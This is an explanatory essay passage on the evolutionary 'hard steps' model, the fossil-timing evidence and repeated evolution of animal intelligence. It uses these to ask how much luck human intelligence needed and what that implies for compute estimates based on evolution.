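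The economist Robin Hanson explained hard steps with an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has to open five locks in turn by trying combinations at random, without remembering failures. The locks have one to five dials with ten numbers each, and take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. With unlimited time, the actual times might be 0.009, 0.08, 1.1, 16 and 200 hours, which would give a good idea of how hard each lock was.

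Now suppose that each person gets only one hour for all five locks and that we hear only about the successes. About one attempt in 10,000 would succeed. Hanson's sample times for a success are 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easiest locks still have clearly shorter times, but the other three times are similar. Even a lock that takes an average of a million years to pick would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a successful attempt.

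Hard steps therefore tend to divide a successful planet's habitable period into roughly equal parts, including the time left after the last step. With *n* hard steps, the expected time left is the habitable period divided by *n* + 1. The chance of completing all the steps within time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ, so the share of successful planets that finish within the first 80 per cent of their habitable period, as Earth did, is 0.8ⁿ. The table assumes a habitable period of 5.5 billion years.

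| Hard steps | Expected time left after the last | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 billion years | 80% |
| 4 | 1.1 billion years | 41% |
| 7 | 690 million years | 21% |
| 12 | 420 million years | 7% |
| 100 | 54 million years | 1 in 5 billion |
| 300 | 18 million years | 1 in 10²⁹ |

Carter originally expected Earth to remain habitable for 10 billion years in total, which suggested only one or two hard steps. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list later estimates that assume a shorter habitable future. Andrew Watson got a best fit of four steps in 2008, Carter got five or six in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), and David Waltham found that the timing was compatible with up to 12, but not with hundreds.

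This limits the number of steps but not their difficulty. If there were seven steps of roughly 470 bits each, only about one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would succeed, and the timing of the steps on those planets would look the same as if all seven were much easier. If the same luck were spread over 300 smaller steps, we would expect Earth to have only about 18 million habitable years left.

### How improbable the steps were

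Snyder-Beattie and colleagues fixed the number of steps and used the dates in the fossil record to estimate how long each step would take on average. Their prior (the probabilities they assigned before looking at the evidence) gave equal weight to every order of magnitude from a few minutes to 10¹⁰ billion years. A few minutes is roughly the fastest that bacteria can double.

A step that took a billion years is unlikely to take only 100 million on average, so the dates are evidence against very short average times. But all average times beyond a certain length fit the dates equally well, because any observers would find that the step was completed within their planet's lifetime, however long it takes on average. The table gives the probability, before and after taking the dates into account, that a planet like Earth has only a tiny chance of completing every step.

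| Steps in the model | Chance of success below 1%: before, after | Chance of success below 1 in 10²⁴: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 58%, 97% | 6%, 32% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 73%, 99.8% | 16%, 70% |
| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 82%, 99.97% | 29%, 89% |

The observable universe has roughly 10²⁴ stars, so a chance per star below 1 in 10²⁴ would probably mean we are alone in it. The dates make a large difference, but much of the pessimism is already in the prior. Assuming four steps, the researchers put an 82 per cent probability on a success rate below 1 per cent before they used any fossil evidence.

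The result also depends on the prior's upper limit. The limit is an average time of 10¹⁰ billion years per step, which corresponds to about 31 bits of luck, so three steps could never need much more than 95 bits, and the model excludes Hard Intelligence by assumption. A lower limit would make intelligence look easier. In the three-step model, it would have to be as low as about 40 billion years for there to be even a 10 per cent probability that planets like Earth succeed more than a tenth of the time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a low limit unreasonable, though they accept that any limit is open to dispute. The timing is good evidence against very easy evolution, but we can't use it to tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in 10²⁴.

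The researchers suggest several ways to test the model. Finding a second, independent origin of life, or evidence that life began within 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable, would show that its origin wasn't extremely improbable. Another test concerns red dwarfs, small stars that last about a trillion years. If their planets were as suitable as ours, the extra time would make successes there between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ times as common, depending on the number of steps. We orbit a different kind of star, so they predict that something makes red dwarfs' planets at least 10,000 times less suitable for complex life.

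### Waiting for oxygen

Carter rejected the idea that our evolution was easy, partly because he could think of no reason why our arrival should have been delayed. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reply that Earth scientists know of many possible reasons. People can't live permanently where there is less than about 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen, a limit inferred from the highest human settlements. The atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about 400 million years, so humans couldn't have lived during the first 91 per cent of Earth's history. Eukaryotes and animals also need oxygen, though far less, and probably couldn't have evolved during the first half of Earth's history.

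Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. In their account, photosynthesis slowly changed the atmosphere, and each new kind of life evolved fairly soon after conditions allowed it. If they are right, much of evolution's computational budget was used before conditions allowed humans to evolve, and the long delay isn't evidence that the search was difficult.

Some steps, such as the origin of eukaryotes, appear to have happened only once, which also needs explaining. One possibility is that other cases left no trace. All plants and most algae owe their photosynthesis to a single event more than a billion years ago, when a cell took in a bacterium and kept it. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same about 100 million years ago, though biologists long thought the first event was unique. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had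 lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about the second event.

Another possibility is that the first organisms to evolve a trait kept others from evolving it, by outcompeting them before they could perfect it. Life may even have removed the conditions it needed to originate, by adding oxygen to an atmosphere that had none.

These explanations weaken the inference from "it happened once" to "it was improbable". They don't fully explain Carter's coincidence, because it is still unclear why the atmosphere took about as long to change as the Sun takes to make Earth uninhabitable. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that oxygenation might have been lucky too, and don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. They suggest that oxygen could build up faster on other planets.

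Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, keeps the hard steps but adds the delays. He estimates that Earth spent about 1.5 billion years adjusting to earlier steps before the next ones became possible. If *T* is the habitable period and *D* the total delay, the last of *n* hard steps is expected at

(*nT* + *D*)/(*n* + 1).

If *T* is 5.7 billion years and there is no delay, four steps best fit our arrival after about 4.6 billion years. With a delay of 1.5 billion years, two steps give an arrival time of 4.3 billion years, and three give about 4.65 billion. Watson's preferred candidates for the steps are the origin of oxygen-producing photosynthesis, the origin of eukaryotes, and whatever separated humans from other animals.

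A longer future for Earth would also favour fewer hard steps. Mills and colleagues cite estimates of up to 1.9 billion more habitable years. If Earth had that long left, only about 8 per cent of planets that complete seven hard steps would do so as early as ours did.

Astronomers may be able to settle part of this dispute. If Watson is right, planets with oxygen-rich atmospheres should be extremely rare, whereas Mills and colleagues expect them to be common among old Earth-like planets. Oxygen can build up without life, so Watson recommends looking for it together with gases such as methane, which would soon disappear unless something kept replacing them.

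### Hard steps in recent human evolution

Timing also limits how much luck could have contributed to the last few million years of our evolution. Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last happened recently. The other six would be scattered at random through Earth's history, and there would be less than a 1 per cent chance that any fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer that this period contained at most one hard step.

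The last step, to a technological species, could plausibly have been hard if animals such as octopuses, dinosaurs or parrots could have taken it, but this is much less plausible if it needed an ape. If the step became possible only with the first great apes, about 16 million years ago, and more than a billion years remained for it to happen, a hard step had only about a 1.4 per cent chance of happening so soon. But Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have evolved at any time in the past 500 million years. If many kinds of animals could have taken the step for that long, the chance that it would have happened by now is about 31 per cent.

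The luck may also have come before its effects were visible. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a hypothetical case in which intelligence has two parts, one that selection could improve gradually and one so hard to find that it appeared only by luck. If the lucky part came first, our ancestors could have carried it for a long time before selection improved the other part enough to produce a human mind.

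### Luck and the evolution anchor

If evolution was lucky, an engineer who repeated all of its roughly 10⁴¹ neural operations would probably not get a human-like mind. Shulman and Bostrom warn that engineers might have to simulate evolution on vast numbers of planets. If one planet in 10²² succeeds, the simulations would take about 10⁶³ operations.

Running one simulated planet for longer could take far less computation than simulating more planets. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ while that chance remains small. With five steps, doubling the time therefore raises the chance 32-fold, while doubling the number of planets only doubles it. The table assumes that the steps are equally hard, that Earth's chance was 1 in 10²², and that the simulated planet stays habitable indefinitely.

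| Hard steps | Running time needed for even odds, compared with Earth's | Neural operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10²² times | about 10⁶³ |
| 2 | about 10¹¹ times | about 10⁵² |
| 5 | about 45,000 times | about 5 × 10⁴⁵ |

Every step has to happen unusually early on a planet with limited time. Given enough time, the simulation can run until each step happens in turn, much as selection finds many small targets one after another.

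The saving depends on the total luck being modest. If one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ succeeds, five equally unlikely steps would still require about 10²⁰⁰ times Earth's running time. In an infinite universe, we can't rule out that much luck in advance, so the evolution anchor can't serve as a firm upper limit unless other evidence limits how much luck was involved.

### Intelligence that evolved more than once

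The selection effect guarantees that we will find one line of evolution leading to intelligence, but not a second. Suppose an ability takes 73 bits of luck, which is a chance of about 1 in 10²². With 10²² planets, it would be unsurprising for our ancestors to have it, but the chance that a particular other lineage on Earth had also evolved it independently would still be about 1 in 10²². An ability that several lineages evolved separately therefore can't have needed much luck, given what those lineages already shared.

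Moravec gives octopuses as one example. Their last common ancestor with us was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and was also an ancestor of earthworms and nematodes, yet octopuses evolved good memories and tool use. Among vertebrates, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food from a tube. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that describes elephants as comparable to great apes, based on their tool use, sense of number and ability to recognise themselves in mirrors.

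Birds and mammals could have inherited their intelligence from a common ancestor, in which case they would count as one success. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes a long dispute over this. In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten found that a region of the bird brain called the dorsal ventricular ridge has circuits like those of the mammalian neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain. He concluded that both groups had inherited these circuits from the lizard-like ancestor they shared 320 million years ago. Decades later, Luis Puelles found that the two regions grow from different parts of the embryo, which suggested that they evolved separately.

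Studies published in *Science* in February 2025 combined the two approaches by tracking cell types from embryo to adult. Fernando García-Moreno's team compared chickens, mice and geckos, and found that similar adult circuits form at different times, in different orders and in different places. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Bastienne Zaremba's team compared chickens, mice and reptiles, and found that birds share most types of inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, with mammals and reptiles. But the excitatory types, which activate other neurons, have diverged outside the region around the hippocampus.

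The circuits for complex thought therefore probably evolved separately, but from partly shared components. A third study found that mice, chickens and humans share some stretches of DNA that influence how these brain regions develop. The researchers still disagree about whether Karten or Puelles was closer to the truth.

Some birds can plan and use tools without a layered neocortex. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün told Quanta Magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same" as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. If advanced cognition required one extremely rare arrangement of neurons, we wouldn't expect birds to have it.

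### What repeated evolution leaves open

All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom count neurons among the features that evolved only once. Producing the first neurons could have taken any amount of luck. The common ancestor may also have had some less obvious advantage, such as a mechanism that made nervous systems unusually easy to enlarge. Similarly, eyes evolved many times with very different structures, but all of them use proteins called opsins, and some of the genes that regulate their development are shared too.

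Crows, elephants and apes also evolved on the same planet, so a favourable climate, or an asteroid that removed competitors at the right time, could have helped all of them. Their successes are separate tests of what evolution can do on Earth, but we can't use them to estimate how common planets like Earth are.

Human-level intelligence is the largest gap in this evidence, because only our lineage reached it. Shulman and Bostrom warn that the brains of crows or octopuses may work in ways that evolution couldn't extend to human abilities, just as a chess program can beat every human player without being a step towards general intelligence. Mills and colleagues are less convinced that humans are so different, since other animals use tools, solve problems and pass on learned behaviour. These abilities are parts of human intelligence, but no other species has combined them into anything like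 science.

The absence of another intelligent species today is weak evidence that the last step was hard. Humans may have taken the role that such a species would have filled, and may have helped drive other human species, such as the Neanderthals, to extinction. There has also been little time for another to evolve. Even if one evolved every 10 million years on average, the chance of another appearing in the 300,000 years since *Homo sapiens* evolved would be only 3 per cent.

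The fact that no species like ours came before us is more informative. At that rate, the first such species should have appeared soon after conditions allowed it, and the chance of a 400-million-year wait would be about 1 in 10¹⁷. Either the last step is much harder than that rate implies, or animals capable of taking it appeared only recently.

### Luck that leaves no trace in the timing

The hard-steps model covers only lucky events that become more likely the longer evolution runs. Shulman and Bostrom describe another kind of luck, in which an early accident permanently determines whether human-level intelligence can evolve. Suppose nervous systems evolve easily, but most designs can never lead to human-level intelligence, and whichever appears first takes over all the available niches. Most planets would then never produce such intelligence, while the history of those that did would look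 ordinary. Mills and colleagues discuss similar "try-once" steps for planets, such as having a suitable mass and composition from the start.

A hundred accidents of this kind, each with even odds, would take 100 bits of luck without delaying the appearance of intelligence. Intelligence evolved more than once, which limits when these accidents could have happened. If they came after our ancestors split from those of octopuses, each lineage would have needed its own luck to become as intelligent as it did, whereas one run of luck before the split would have been enough for both.

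Catastrophes could also hide some hard steps. The model assumes that a completed step is permanent, but an asteroid can wipe out the organisms that achieved it. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) adds such setbacks to the model. If catastrophes affect complex life more than simple life, the steps cluster towards the present, so the past 500 million years could contain hard steps that researchers have overlooked. Shulman and Bostrom expect the effect to be modest at plausible rates of catastrophe, because a longer wait also gives each step more chances to occur.

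The evidence therefore counts strongly against a history in which evolution had to wait for hundreds of improbable steps, and against any need for great luck between the first simple nervous systems and animals as clever as crows. It allows a few steps, perhaps up to a dozen, of almost any improbability. Human minds could still have taken 3,000 bits of luck, but nearly all of it would have to have come either before our ancestors split from those of octopuses or in the last step from clever animals to people.
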